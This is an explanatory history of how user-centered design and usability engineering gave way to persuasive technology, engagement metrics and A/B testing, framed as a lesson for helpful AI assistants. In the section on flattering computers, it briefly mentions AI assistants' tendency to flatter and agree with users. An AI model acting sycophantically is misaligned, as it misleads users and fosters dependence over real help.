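# How user-centered design turned into engagement optimization, and what that history says about helpful AI assistants

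## What user-centered design set out to do

User-centered design is the practice of designing a system by studying its users and their tasks, testing with them, and revising the system until they can do what they came to do. It developed in the early 1980s, largely in computer companies' research labs, as a way to make office machines and software fit the people who worked with them. Thirty years later, the makers of social media and phone apps used many of the same methods to get people to use their products longer and more often. That history raises the questions of which measures, incentives and decisions drove the change, and whether "helpfulness", the quality AI developers train their assistants toward and judge them on, has begun to change in the same way.

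The designers of the 1980s were reacting against a common practice in their own field. *Software Usability Engineering* (Good, 1988) describes how many of their colleagues designed screens and commands by personal preference or by what seemed conceptually elegant. Good was writing from Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers. This approach could work when the users were engineers too, but it worked much less well for clerks, managers and secretaries, whose needs had little in common with a programmer's.

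### Three principles from IBM

In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis, two researchers at IBM, published three principles for designing usable systems. The first was an early focus on users and tasks, which meant that designers should find out directly how the intended users think, behave and feel about their work, and what that work consists of, if possible by bringing some of them onto the design team. In *How to Design Usable Systems* (1995), Gould described a group building an interface for a specific list of executives. The designers worked in the same building as the executives but had never talked with them or visited their offices. Gould considered the users the experts, and thought neither their managers nor a market research department could stand in for them.

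Empirical measurement came second. Early on, people react to printed scenarios and draft manuals. Later, they do real work on simulations and prototypes while the designers watch, record and analyze what they do. The goals have to be specific enough that a design can fail them. *The 1984 Olympic Message System* (Gould, Boies and colleagues, 1987) gives the example of a shop till. After 30 minutes of training, a file clerk from a temporary agency should handle each customer's purchase in 1.5 minutes and ask a supervisor no more than 0.3 questions per customer on average.

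The third principle, iterative design, rests on the view that designers, however good, will not get a system right the first few times, so they must plan to test and fix it repeatedly.

Gould and Lewis collected evidence that their three principles were not as obvious as they can sound. They asked roughly 450 system designers and developers to write down the steps they would recommend for designing an office system. Twenty-six percent named none of the principles, 35 percent named one, and 39 percent named two or more. *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* (Cockton, 2008) points out that the respondents were volunteers at talks and classes on human factors at IBM. People who go to such talks probably care more about users than their colleagues do, so the industry as a whole may have scored worse. But designers may well do things on a project that they don't think to list in a survey.

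### The Olympic Message System

In 1983 and 1984, before the 1985 article, Gould and four colleagues at IBM built the Olympic Message System, partly to find out whether a team could follow the principles under pressure. It was a voice mail service for the roughly 10,000 athletes and officials at the 1984 Games in Los Angeles, most of them far from family and friends. An athlete dialed in from a push-button telephone, keyed in a country code, a surname and a password, and heard messages in the sender's voice. A parent in Ireland could call the Irish Olympic committee's office in Los Angeles, where staff connected the call to the son's mailbox. The service worked in 12 languages, and the team could not postpone its opening.

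The team began testing before it had written any code. Gould and colleagues recorded the following main tests in a project diary and their later paper.

| Test | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed scenarios of each dialogue, from December 1983 | Designers, prospective users, management | The team dropped receipts for heard messages, group mailings, and automatic calls to athletes with new messages |
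| Simulation on computer terminals | Laboratory staff and visitors | Shorter spoken menus; help messages drawn from what stuck users wished they knew |
| Demonstrations by telephone, February 1984 | Mainly people from outside the United States with little knowledge of computers | Fewer functions, since each one added another spoken prompt |
| Trial calls by "family and friends" | People in homes, offices and schools, with further calls from six South American countries | A worked example in the pamphlet; callers could no longer replay or revise a message |
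| Mock-up of an information kiosk in a laboratory hallway | Hundreds of passers-by | New positions for screen and telephone; guides labeled "Deutsch" instead of "German" |
| Prototype test | About 100 people | Better timing of automatic help; a way to detect that a speaker had stopped |
| Five-day field test, April 1984 | Competitors from 65 countries | A list of 57 usability problems to fix |

By April, after several rounds of testing with only English speakers, the team thought its sign-on procedure was good. In the field test, delegations from Oman, Colombia, Pakistan, Japan and Korea could not use it at all because of the language barrier. Some Europeans took "country code" for an international dialing prefix, so the team changed the prompt to ask for a "three-letter Olympic country code". Some users from the Middle East and the Far East did not know whether to enter their first or last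 name, and the instructions told them to copy the spelling on their badges. The opening prompt, in English and then French, was too long for newcomers, who waited for silence before pressing anything. The team cut it to English, with French available at the press of a key. By the end, the team had revised the athletes' user guide more than 200 times.

The system ran around the clock for four weeks and never went down entirely. The team saw in the villages that athletes liked it, and also cited heavy use as a sign of success. Forty percent of the athletes and officials tried it at least once, and the log recorded 43,185 uses, about one a minute. Usage counts were therefore part of the case for user-centered design from early on. However, athletes and officials signed on 31,407 times but listened to only 17,213 messages and sent fewer than 9,000, so several thousand sign-ons apparently ended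 with no message heard or sent. The total counts those sign-ons the same as ones in which someone heard a greeting from home.

It is hard to say how much of the success came from the principles. Gould and colleagues acknowledged that one system built by one method proves nothing about other methods, and they also credited a forceful leader, ample support from IBM and a deadline that everyone believed in. They admitted that they had not set formal target values at the outset, though they urged others to do so. Cockton went further, finding no example of measurement leading to a good system in the cases that the IBM group reported over the years, and he reduced the method to "ask, watch, listen and fix". The Olympic project mostly supports his view, since nearly every change in the table came from a remark or from seeing somebody stuck. The group's own wording also shifted from measurement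 towards testing with users. A 1991 version of the principles, which Baecker (1998) reproduced for his students in *Interactive System Design Methodologies; Design Principles and Guidelines*, replaces "empirical measurement" with early and continual user testing and adds a fourth principle, that manuals, training, help and interface should evolve together under one management.

### Success as a finished task

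User-centered design got its lasting name from *User Centered System Design*, a 1986 book edited by Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, and Stephen Draper. Norman's chapter described two gulfs that a designer has to bridge. The first is between what a person intends and the actions the machine allows, and the second is between what the machine has done and what the person can understand of it. In both cases, the designer starts from the person's intention and takes it as given.

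Industry wanted a method it could put in a project plan, and at Digital and IBM this became "usability engineering". Good described how it worked for VAX NOTES, a program for online group discussions. Before release, the team set a worst acceptable, a planned and a best conceivable level for each of three qualities. To measure initial use, the team gave new users 14 small tasks that an expert could finish in three minutes and counted the successful interactions in the first half hour. It had planned for three or four, but users managed 13, so the team concluded that it had aimed too low. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, users gave the program 67, exactly as planned. The team also planned to eliminate half of the serious errors that people had made with the prototypes, and it eliminated 72 percent.

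The group at Digital logged behavior too. Logs from an experimental text editor showed that people went from the down arrow to the left arrow more than twice as often as between any other pair of arrow keys. This was part of the reason Digital arranged the arrow keys on its keyboard in an inverted T. Good said that users should know when a program is logging them and should be able to choose a version that doesn't.

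In *A Great Leap Forward*, a memoir of the profession's early years, Dumas (2007) recalled that he first had to persuade clients that usability mattered at all. Apple's Macintosh, launched in 1984, seemed to show that ease of use sells, and after that the argument was about how much to spend on it. Cost-benefit studies followed, with workplace productivity as the main benefit.

In 1998 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 9241-11, which defines usability as the extent to which particular users can use a product to reach particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach the goal, and efficiency is how much time, effort or money they spend doing so. Satisfaction covers their comfort and their attitude to the product. An evaluator can measure all three, for example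 by recording how many of 20 clerks complete an order correctly, how long they take on average, and how they rate the program.

Under this definition, a good product saves its users time. The till clerk should need 1.5 minutes per customer, and one minute would be better. Gould told of a colleague who spent two weeks watching crews install large IBM computers. The company then color-coded the cables and packed each manual with the machine it described, and installation time fell to a fifth of what it had been. If people had started spending twice as long with a product, a designer of that period would have considered it a fault.

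### Users who could leave

For most of the computer's early history, people had no choice about using one. Grudin (2012) put this at the center of *A Moving Target*, his history of the field. An airline's reservation clerk has to use the reservation system, while a traveler booking her own flight can choose not to, and Grudin called her use discretionary. Employers wanted workers like the clerk to operate systems quickly and reliably after little training, and the older discipline of human factors made this possible.

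Computer prices then fell. Between 1981 and 1984 the IBM PC, the Macintosh and many other machines reached the market, and software companies began to sell boxed programs to large numbers of people with no technical background and little or no training. Computer and telephone companies hired experimental psychologists to study these customers. Much of the new research concerned beginners, because a first experience matters a lot when people are free to give up. Grudin suggested that the field began either because psychologists saw a chance to shape a better future or because managers saw millions of unfamiliar customers coming, and both can be true. He also cautioned that people can lose the choice to use software, as they did when word processing became a job requirement.

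The shift changed what designers could learn from a usage log. The clerk's daily sign-ons reflect her shift pattern, but a traveler who comes back next month has chosen the program over a telephone call, a travel agent and perhaps a rival program, so her return is some evidence that the first visit went well. Her return is also worth money to a seller who hopes for another purchase. Neither reason had applied to the clerk, and together they made it worth measuring the return rate, the share of users who come back within a set period. The rate was also easy to measure, and websites would later compare it across versions of a page in A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen users.

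But a return visit is only a proxy measure, an easy count that stands in for something valued but harder to measure, in this case whether the traveler was served well. Engagement (logged use of a product, such as clicks, comments, time spent or messages sent) is also a proxy, and so are laboratory scores. Good conceded that a usability specification is a "constricted and incomplete" definition of usability, and that a product could meet its specification and still be unusable or fail in the market.

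A proxy measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems have a reason to push it up. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. Suppose two travel sites each serve 100 people a week. On the first, 90 people book the trip they wanted, and the site logs 200 visits because satisfied customers return to check their times. On the second, only 55 book the trip they wanted, many of the others give up, and the site logs 120 visits. So far, the site with more visits is also the one that serves more people well.

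Now suppose the owner of the first site promises its designers a bonus for more visits. They stop showing the confirmation code at the end of a booking and make customers return for it the next day. Of the 90 who book, 80 come back and 10 forget and lose their seats. Visits rise from 200 to 280, a gain of 40 percent, while successful trips fall from 90 to 80. The log is still accurate, but the added visits come from people returning for their codes. A 1980s-style usability test would have exposed the problem, since the task takes a day longer and fails more often.

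### Whose goal, and whose money

Somebody has to choose the task for such a test, and early user-centered design offered little guidance on who that should be. Cockton complained that Gould and Lewis wrote only about work and did not address a design's purpose or whom it benefits. This gap did little harm in offices, because the employer had usually set the goal before the designer arrived. But someone at home with a free evening has no assigned goal, and may have only a vague idea of "what they came to do."

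A similar difficulty arises when the customer who pays for a system is not the person who uses it. Gould began his list of design steps with the problem the customer wants solved, yet he treated the users as the experts. With office systems, the customer was often a company and the users were its staff. A faster till helps the shop, but whether it helps the clerk depends on what the shop does with the time saved. The three principles gave designers no guidance for cases where customers and users disagree.

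The IBM researchers' informal answer was to watch what people did with a prototype. The voice mail software beneath the Olympic system began as a dictation tool for traveling executives, but its trial users preferred to send each other spoken messages, so IBM changed the product's purpose. In this case, behavior was a better guide to what people wanted than the designers' plan. But behavior can be a guide only while the product doesn't change what people want, and Gould's own table of the components of usability already listed, under advertising, motivating the user to use the system. In the late 1990s, captology, the study of computers as persuasive technology, made that kind of influence its subject.

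## Persuasive technology at Stanford and in the app industry, 1997 to 2014

BJ Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford University, introduced captology in 1997 at CHI, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction. Captology is the study of persuasive technology, meaning interactive technology built to change what people think or do. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), the notice for that session, gave three examples: a CD-ROM that entices children to eat more fruit and vegetables, a pocket organizer that gets students to spend money wisely, and a web agent that persuades a retired couple to keep working on their home page even though it seems difficult. The third example differs from the others because the target behavior is computer use itself, so success would mean more hours at the computer.

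User-centered designers had taken people's goals as given. A captologist set out to strengthen or change them.

### What makes a computer persuasive

A year later, Fogg (1998) laid out the program in *Persuasive Computers*, defining persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". A rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas doesn't count, because nobody intended that effect. Computers have no intentions either, so by this definition a computer is persuasive only when people intend it to persuade.

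Fogg called the intention endogenous when it comes from the product's makers, as with a video game written to teach children good health habits. It is exogenous when it comes from whoever provides the product, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organizer hoping he will become tidier. It is autogenous when people adopt a product to change themselves, as a dieter does with a calorie counter. The dieter is closest to the user of the 1980s because she chooses her own goal. But Fogg advised researchers to concentrate on endogenous cases, where designers build the persuasive techniques into the product. This was a sensible way to limit a research topic, and it meant that the field mostly studied products whose makers had chosen the goal.

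The paper's "functional triad" sorts the ways a computer can persuade into three roles, which Fogg illustrated with an imaginary office recycling bin. As a tool, the bin weighs the paper and calculates how many trees the office has saved. As a medium, it shows a picture of a tree that grows as the paper goes in. As a social actor, it thanks each person aloud. Fogg noted that tools can persuade simply by making a behavior easier. Usability engineers also tried to make things easier, so one design change could belong to both fields. For example, a shorter checkout form saves buyers time and increases sales.

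Fogg wanted the new field to judge its success by behavior change. He argued that behavior is harder to change than attitudes, matters more in practice, and can be measured without relying on self-reports. These are good scientific reasons, since people are bad at reporting things like what they eat. But the usability standard that appeared in the same year counted satisfaction as one of the three parts of usability. Evaluators had to ask people about satisfaction, because a log can show that someone stayed an hour longer but not whether she was glad she did.

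Fogg listed four ethically doubtful products and worked out who gained and who lost from each. One was a slot machine with animation and narration that made gambling more compelling. Another was an installer that seemed to require registration and then dialed the company to pass on personal information. In most cases the company gained and individuals lost money, privacy or freedom. Fogg thought no single ethical code would suit every case, but he asked all designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He wanted researchers to find persuasive products, study their side effects, publish their findings, and take action if a product did harm. His main remedy was to educate people so they could recognize the techniques or use them for their own ends, though designers of products like the slot machine could learn from the same education.

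### Computers that flatter

The social actor was the least familiar part of the triad, and Fogg had already tested it with Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor of communication. In their study, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection* (Miura and Nittono) describes the game in detail. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to improve its guesses. The computer then praised some players who believed that the praise reflected the quality of their questions, and others who knew that it had nothing to do with what they had typed. A third group got only generic feedback.

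Compared with the generic group, the flattered players reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers were much like those of the players who believed the praise was sincere. The flattered players knew the praise had nothing to do with their work, but it still raised the kind of ratings that a usability questionnaire collects.

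The experiment was small, with about 14 people per group, and later researchers reproduced only part of the result. Miura and Nittono report that in a 2004 study with the same game, experienced computer users felt better after flattery and rated the computer's performance higher, but did not like the computer more. In their own version, with 50 students in the final analysis, flattery made players calmer. The students didn't like the flattering computer any better than a silent one or agree to do more extra work for it. In a separate quiz, some of the students found the praise hard to believe or even annoying.

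Real help may influence people's behavior more than compliments do. In a companion study, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and worked longer. In *The Media Equation*, a review of a book on the Stanford research, Dourish found the results intriguing but doubted that they supported such broad conclusions, partly because it was unclear what "flattery" meant in this setting. The question has come up again with AI assistants, whose tendency to flatter and agree with users is called sycophancy, as in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

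### A golden rule for persuaders

Two members of Fogg's lab tried to turn its ethical concerns into rules. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, held that a machine can't bear responsibility for persuading anyone, so the responsibility falls on the people who make and buy it, and partly on the person who gives in. They proposed eight principles, here in shortened form:

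- The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology.
- So must the motive.
- Designers answer for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.
- They respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
- Any product that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
- Designers disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
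- The product must not misinform.
- Designers never try to persuade people of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

The last principle is the golden rule. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander supported it with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls: people who didn't know whether they would be the persuader or the persuaded would want persuasion to benefit both. They also described a case that the rule handles badly, in which a father who smokes a pack a day designs a program to stop his teenage son from smoking, although he would not accept such persuasion himself. They concluded that a design that breaks a principle needs closer scrutiny but is not necessarily unethical.

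The test is harder to apply to an endless feed, which loads more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom. Its designer would probably consent to being persuaded to see more of her friends' news, but probably not to being persuaded to stay up 40 minutes later than she meant to. Both descriptions fit the same feature, so her verdict depends on which one she considers. The feed also passes if its designer happily scrolls all evening, whatever it does to a 14-year-old. Rawls's version is stricter because the designer has to imagine being the reader who loses sleep, but she still needs to know how many such readers there are.

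The third principle applies more clearly to the feed. Once a company has logs showing when people use the feed at night, lost sleep is a predictable outcome, and the designers are responsible for it. But all eight principles concern technology made to persuade, so they may not cover a designer who can honestly say that she removed the "next page" button to save readers a click.

Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* came out a few years later, and Jakob Nielsen, one of the best-known usability consultants, welcomed it as opening the next frontier in his field. He recommended it to readers because its advice would help their businesses grow, and because they would need to teach their children to recognize this new kind of manipulation. He thought it was partly beside the point to ask whether the techniques were ethical, since companies would use them anyway. He considered persuasion fine if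 users had asked for it and wrong if it relied on deception, with most cases in between. Nielsen recommended the book even though he recognized that ordinary usability work seldom raised such dilemmas, because an easier website is good for both the company and its customers.

### The Facebook class

On May 24, 2007, Facebook began letting outside developers write apps for its site that spread from friend to friend. Fogg knew in advance, and his team had two voice apps ready. He described the launch in *Mass Interpersonal Persuasion* (Fogg, 2008), a keynote paper in the conference proceedings *Persuasive Technology* (Oinas-Kukkonen, Hasle and colleagues, 2008). One of the first apps, from the music service iLike, gained over a million users in a week. Fogg thought this was the biggest advance in persuasion since radio. A friend's invitation is more persuasive than an advertisement, and software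 could now pass such invitations among millions of people and count the results.

That fall he and Dave McClure, whose growth metrics became popular with startups, taught a course called "Create Engaging Web Apps Using Metrics & Learning on Facebook". *Stanford Hosts Course on Designing Apps in Facebook* (McCloskey, 2007) reports that the instructors promised to teach the design of "persuasive and engaging user experiences". Over 100 students came to the first class, and 75 stayed.

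Grades depended largely on numbers. Students aimed for wide distribution with their first app and engagement with their second, and the instructors measured both with Facebook's statistics and Google Analytics. Fogg and his teaching team wanted students to test several names for an app rather than guess at one, and to choose a button's look, position and wording the same way. Some teams couldn't, because the tools were limited. *What Stanford Learned Building Facebook Apps* (2008) lists among the course's lessons that individual opinions about apps are worthless and that copying a success is cheap and fast. *Ten Million in Ten Weeks* (Moon, 2007) records practical advice from the final presentation, including to "enforce a minimum number of invites".

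The class tested early, measured and revised, much as Gould's team at IBM had, but Gould's team wanted to know whether an athlete could hear his messages. The best-known app from the class, Send Hotness, let people award "hotness" points to friends and compare rankings. Some users no doubt enjoyed it, but the grading plan did not take into account what they had come to Facebook to do. If an app makes people invite ten friends before they can see a result, invitations rise whether or not anyone wanted to send them.

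Accounts of the class give its total installs as 4, 10 or 16 million. The figures differ mostly because they date from different times. The lowest comes from Upcoming, an events website that advertised a talk by the instructors.

| Source | Point in time | Installs | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcoming | Six weeks into the apps' spread | Over 4 million | Over 1 million people |
| Moon | Final presentation, December 12, 2007 | Over 10 million | Over 1 million |
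| Fogg | End of the course, December 2007 | Over 16 million | About 1 million |
| Fogg | March 2008 | Over 25 million | Not given |

The 10 million figure comes from the invitation to the final presentation, so it was probably a little out of date by that evening. In August 2008 Fogg told a reporter for Salon's *Why is Facebook so addictive?* that the apps had reached 16 million installs in six weeks, which looks like a slip of memory. Fogg's paper gives the figure as 16 million people, whereas Carfi (2008), in *BJ Fogg on Persuasive Technology*, wrote that users installed the apps 16 million times. Carfi's wording is safer, since one person could install several apps.

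Daily use, in the last column of the table, stayed at about a million while installs grew from 4 million to 16 million. The figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the later installs added little lasting use. Fogg told Salon that the most viral apps stopped being fun once the novelty wore off, and that moving users "from a dying app to a rising app" became a skill. The students had learned to keep their numbers up this way after people lost interest in an app.

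Later reports gave higher figures for the students' advertising income. In 2008 Fogg reported that his head teaching assistant believed students had earned over $500,000 within a few months. Three years later, Helft's New York Times story *The class that built apps, and fortunes* put the figure at roughly $1 million during the term, and within days Connected Learning Alliance's *How to Make a Million Dollars, One Facebook Class at a Time* (2011) put it at "more than $1 million". The earliest figure is the most plausible, because Send Hotness, which earned money faster than any other app in the class, made $3,000 a day, and even 70 days at that rate would come to only $210,000. The higher total may include apps by the teaching staff. A longer version of Helft's story in the Deccan Herald describes two teaching assistants who spent five hours on an app for sending "hugs", went on to make 70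 such apps, and were soon earning nearly $100,000 a month from advertising.

One team tried a more ambitious idea, an app in which two users raised a virtual child, and failed. A member of that team later built a marketing tool for musicians and said he had learned from watching his classmates succeed with simpler ideas.

### An objection in Oulu

Fogg gave a keynote in Oulu, as did Ian Bogost, a video game scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a critic of captology. Bogost's talk repeated and extended the objections from his book *Persuasive Games*. He argued first that captology had little to do with computers, because Fogg's main techniques, such as leading people step by step to a purchase, watching them, or rewarding them for the right behavior, all work without a computer.

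Bogost's more serious complaint was that in captology the persuader defines the goal and then measures whether people reach it, so the result becomes the only thing of value in the exchange. He preferred the older model of rhetoric, in which a speaker makes an argument and the listener thinks it over, perhaps for years and with no measurable effect. He warned that captology risked becoming manipulation, and that pursuing outcomes regardless of people's wishes leads to coercion.

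He offered Jason Rohrer's small video game *Passage* as an alternative. The player walks a man through a maze from youth to death, with or without a wife, past treasure chests that may be empty. The game always lasts five minutes, so an engagement log would record the same time whether the player was moved or bored. Rohrer does not want the player to do anything in particular afterwards, though players may end up thinking about their own lives.

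Fogg could fairly have replied that some ends are worth measuring. A heart monitor that keeps a patient exercising at a safe pulse helps her whether or not she deliberates about it. Bogost's objection is strongest where the persuader's goal and the user's goal differ. In his 1998 table, Fogg had found that companies gained at individuals' expense in those cases.

### A trigger and a loop

In 2009 Fogg published the model designers know him best for. In this model, a behavior happens when motivation, ability and a trigger (which he later renamed a prompt) come together. People will do a difficult task if they are very motivated, and a very easy one with little motivation, but in both cases they need a trigger.

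Facebook's status line illustrates the model. Salon's reporter noticed that members who hadn't updated their status for a while saw the question "What are you doing right now?" The question was the trigger, and the motivation was the wish for friends' attention. Ability was close to total, since answering took a few words typed into a box already on the screen. A designer who wanted more updates would find it easier to shorten the task and ask more often than to make people care more about their friends. This made the model very practical. It works equally well for getting people to floss, and it includes no way to judge which behaviors are worth having.

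The model describes a single act. In *Hooked* (2014), Nir Eyal, a writer and entrepreneur who has taught at Stanford, turned it into a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. In a photo-sharing app, the trigger is a notification that someone has liked the user's picture, and the action is opening the app. The reward varies because there may be one new like or thirty, from a stranger or an old friend, and the uncertainty makes people want to check. The user then invests by posting another photo or a reply. The new photo attracts more likes, which set off new notifications. Eyal argued that after enough rounds the user no longer needs the notification, because boredom or loneliness becomes the trigger.

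Eyal drew openly on Fogg's model for the second step. The third rests on B. F. Skinner's experiments in the 1950s, in which pigeons pecked most persistently when food came unpredictably. Fogg had already compared users to pigeons in 2008, when he told Salon that status updates "are pellets that keep popping out for the pigeons". But the evidence in *Hooked* comes mainly from products that succeeded. A fair test of the loop would also have to count the many failed apps that sent notifications and collected likes.

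### How much the lab caused

Later accounts sometimes credit Fogg's lab with inventing phones designed to capture attention, and some of the lab's links to the industry are well documented. The encyclopedia entry *B. J. Fogg* lists among his students Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and Tristan Harris, who later campaigned against such design. Stanford mediaX's *Persuasion Through Mobile Devices and Operant Conditioning via Interactive Technology* names John Boyd, a former lab researcher who became a director of research at Facebook in 2014. Several student teams turned their apps into companies, and McClure told Helft that many ideas from the class shaped his investment fund.

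But attendance at a course doesn't show what a student took from it. In Helft's story, the founders mostly credit the class with making them bolder and faster. Edward Baker, who helped create Send Hotness, said it "set the tone for us to try to start something big". McClure called it the realization "that this stuff really works". Neither named a psychological technique he had learned there and later used.

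The order of events also counts against the larger claim. Facebook had 24 million members in May 2007, before the course existed, and outside developers had made over 6,000 apps by the first class. Facebook took no active part in the class, although some of its engineers attended. Fogg himself said it "wouldn't be quite right" to credit excellent teaching for the students' numbers, because Facebook had made them possible. He and his students were largely studying a system that other people had built, and they introduced terms to describe it. Their clearest contribution was probably to show a few hundred investors and developers in Silicon Valley how quickly three students could attract millions of users and sell advertising.

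Fogg has defended his record on the website of the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab. He says that the lab taught ethics from the beginning, that he published on the subject in 1998, and that in 2006 he made a video to warn the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about persuasive technology, including its use in politics. He also describes himself as a longtime champion of Harris's work and says he aims to help people do what they already want to do. The 1998 paper does contain early warnings. But when he graded students in 2007, installs and engagement counted for most of the mark.

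Another of Fogg's courses shows that a different choice was possible but harder. In a class on "inventing peace", he asked each student to create a simple way of measuring empathy or tolerance, whereas Facebook supplied install counts every day for free. One project surveyed players before and after a word game that imitated a charity website. Fogg said their attitudes had shifted measurably and were still different a week later, but he admitted that he did not yet have hard data.

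In *Hooked*, Eyal anticipated some of his critics by telling designers to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it would materially improve users' lives. He called those who could answer yes to neither question "dealers". The second question adds a test of user benefit that the golden rule lacks, but designers still judge their own products. Eyal has since argued that most heavy users are not addicts, that companies should reach out to the minority who are, and that the rest can learn to manage their own attention, the subject of his 2019 book *Indistractable*. Users can switch off notifications, but companies can keep testing new ones.

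By 2008, that kind of testing was already routine at firms that had not learned it from a Stanford course. Fogg told Salon about a lunch with an executive from RockYou, then the largest advertising network on Facebook. The executive took three calls from his office during the meal, all about that day's metrics, and said the company changed its ads daily based on how people responded.

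## How online experiments and growth metrics changed what counted as good design, 2000 to 2015

RockYou's daily adjustments were a rough version of what larger web companies had built whole systems to do. Google ran about 12,000 randomized experiments in 2009, and only about a tenth of them led to a change in the business. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues cited that figure in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) to show how often designers' ideas fail. At Microsoft, where they worked, only a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were supposed to improve. In an online experiment, teams compare totals from thousands of people rather than watching people get stuck, as Gould's team had done to find out what was wrong with a design.

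### How an A/B test works

Microsoft's MSN Real Estate site had a "Find a home" box that sent visitors to partner sites, which paid Microsoft a referral fee. The team tested six designs for the box, including the current one. Software assigned each visitor to a design at random and showed the same design on later visits, so apart from chance, the groups differed only in the design they saw. The site logged what people did, and analysts calculated the average revenue per user for each design. They then checked whether the differences were larger than chance alone would usually produce. At the 95 percent confidence level that Microsoft used, two identical versions will appear to differ about one time in 20. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10 percent.

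This improved on laboratory testing for some questions. The visitors were looking for homes for themselves, on their own computers, and a team could compare six finished designs without arguing about taste.

But online experiments need far fewer people to detect an effect on a common action than on a rare one. Suppose a design change makes people 5 percent more likely to do something. If half of all visitors normally do it, as with clicking a popular button, a team needs about 6,000 people per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If only one visitor in 20 does it, as with booking a hotel, the team needs about 120,000 per version.

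Experiments also miss effects that appear after the test ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, cites a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Slow effects are hard to measure even in longer tests, because someone who clears her browser's cookies looks like a new user. Experiments also miss effects that leave no trace in the log, such as a user's regret.

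### Choosing the score

An experiment produces many numbers, which often support different conclusions, so a team needs to decide in advance which measure it will use to judge the result. Kohavi and colleagues call this the overall evaluation criterion, a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. It can be a single metric, such as revenue per user at MSN Real Estate, or a weighted combination of several. They advised companies to base it on a customer's lifetime value, and warned against any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business.

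At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, two of the executives' main long-term goals were query share, meaning Bing's share of all searches, and revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. Then a bug in an experiment caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more relevant than the ordinary results. If Bing had judged the experiment by those two measures, it would have chosen the worse results.

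Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the monthly total of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session should normally fall, since a person who finds the answer at once doesn't need to search again. But the number also falls when people give up, so the team should reduce it only as long as users still complete their tasks. Sessions per user should rise, assuming satisfied people come back more often. The number of users can't be used to judge a test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version.

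For example, 1,000 users who each make 10 visits a month and two queries per visit produce 20,000 queries a month. If worse results push the average to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22,000. If annoyed users then cut their visits from 10 to 9.5, the total is 20,900, still 4.5 percent higher than before. The executives would see growth even though people were working harder to find what they wanted and coming back less often.

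In early 2011, Microsoft deliberately worsened search results for some users to measure how their engagement changed. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes the experiment, which randomly split 2.2 million people into two groups and gave one an older, weaker ranking program for 47 days. Queries per session rose by more than 2 percent on the first day. Sessions per user rose for three days before they began to fall, and the fall took almost two weeks to reach statistical significance. A one-week test would therefore have shown more queries and no reliable change in sessions.

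Most people in the weaker group saw little damage, because the top few results for many searches stayed the same. Song and colleagues followed roughly 5,000 people who first saw a seriously worsened result after the third week. Their daily sessions soon dropped by about 5 percent compared with similar users of the normal version, and at worst by 20 percent. They also began to enter easier searches, such as the name of a site they already knew.

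One logged measure did fall as soon as the search results got worse. This was the success rate, which Song and colleagues defined as the share of queries where the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. It is close to what usability engineers meant by effectiveness. So the Bing bug is better evidence against relying on a badly chosen score than against using experiments or logs.

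Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion for evaluating experiments. They would have preferred tasks per user but had no good way to identify tasks. Sessions per user makes sense for a search engine because people arrive with their own questions and can easily switch to a rival. It means less for a social app, which can prompt a session by sending a notification.

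### Google's HEART framework

In *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010), the Google researchers Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu used the acronym PULSE for the usual measures of a website's health: page views, uptime, latency (delay), seven-day active users and earnings. They pointed out that page views can rise because a feature is popular or because people are lost in it. The number of active users could grow even if every user left each week, as long as enough new ones arrived.

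They proposed five categories of user-centered measures to use alongside PULSE, with the acronym HEART.

| Category | What it covers | Example at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Attitudes, such as satisfaction and perceived ease of use | Weekly survey of iGoogle users after a redesign of this personalized home page |
| Engagement | How often, how intensively or how deeply people use a product | Share of Gmail's active users who visited on five or more days in the past week |
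| Adoption | How many new users start in a given period | New visitors to Google Finance during the market crash of September 2008 |
| Retention | How many users from one period are still present later | Rate at which those new visitors kept using Google Finance |
| Task success | Completion, time and errors | Error rates when Google Maps replaced its two types of search box with one |

A team could leave out categories that didn't fit its product. Rodden and colleagues thought engagement, for example, might mean little for software that people have to use at work.

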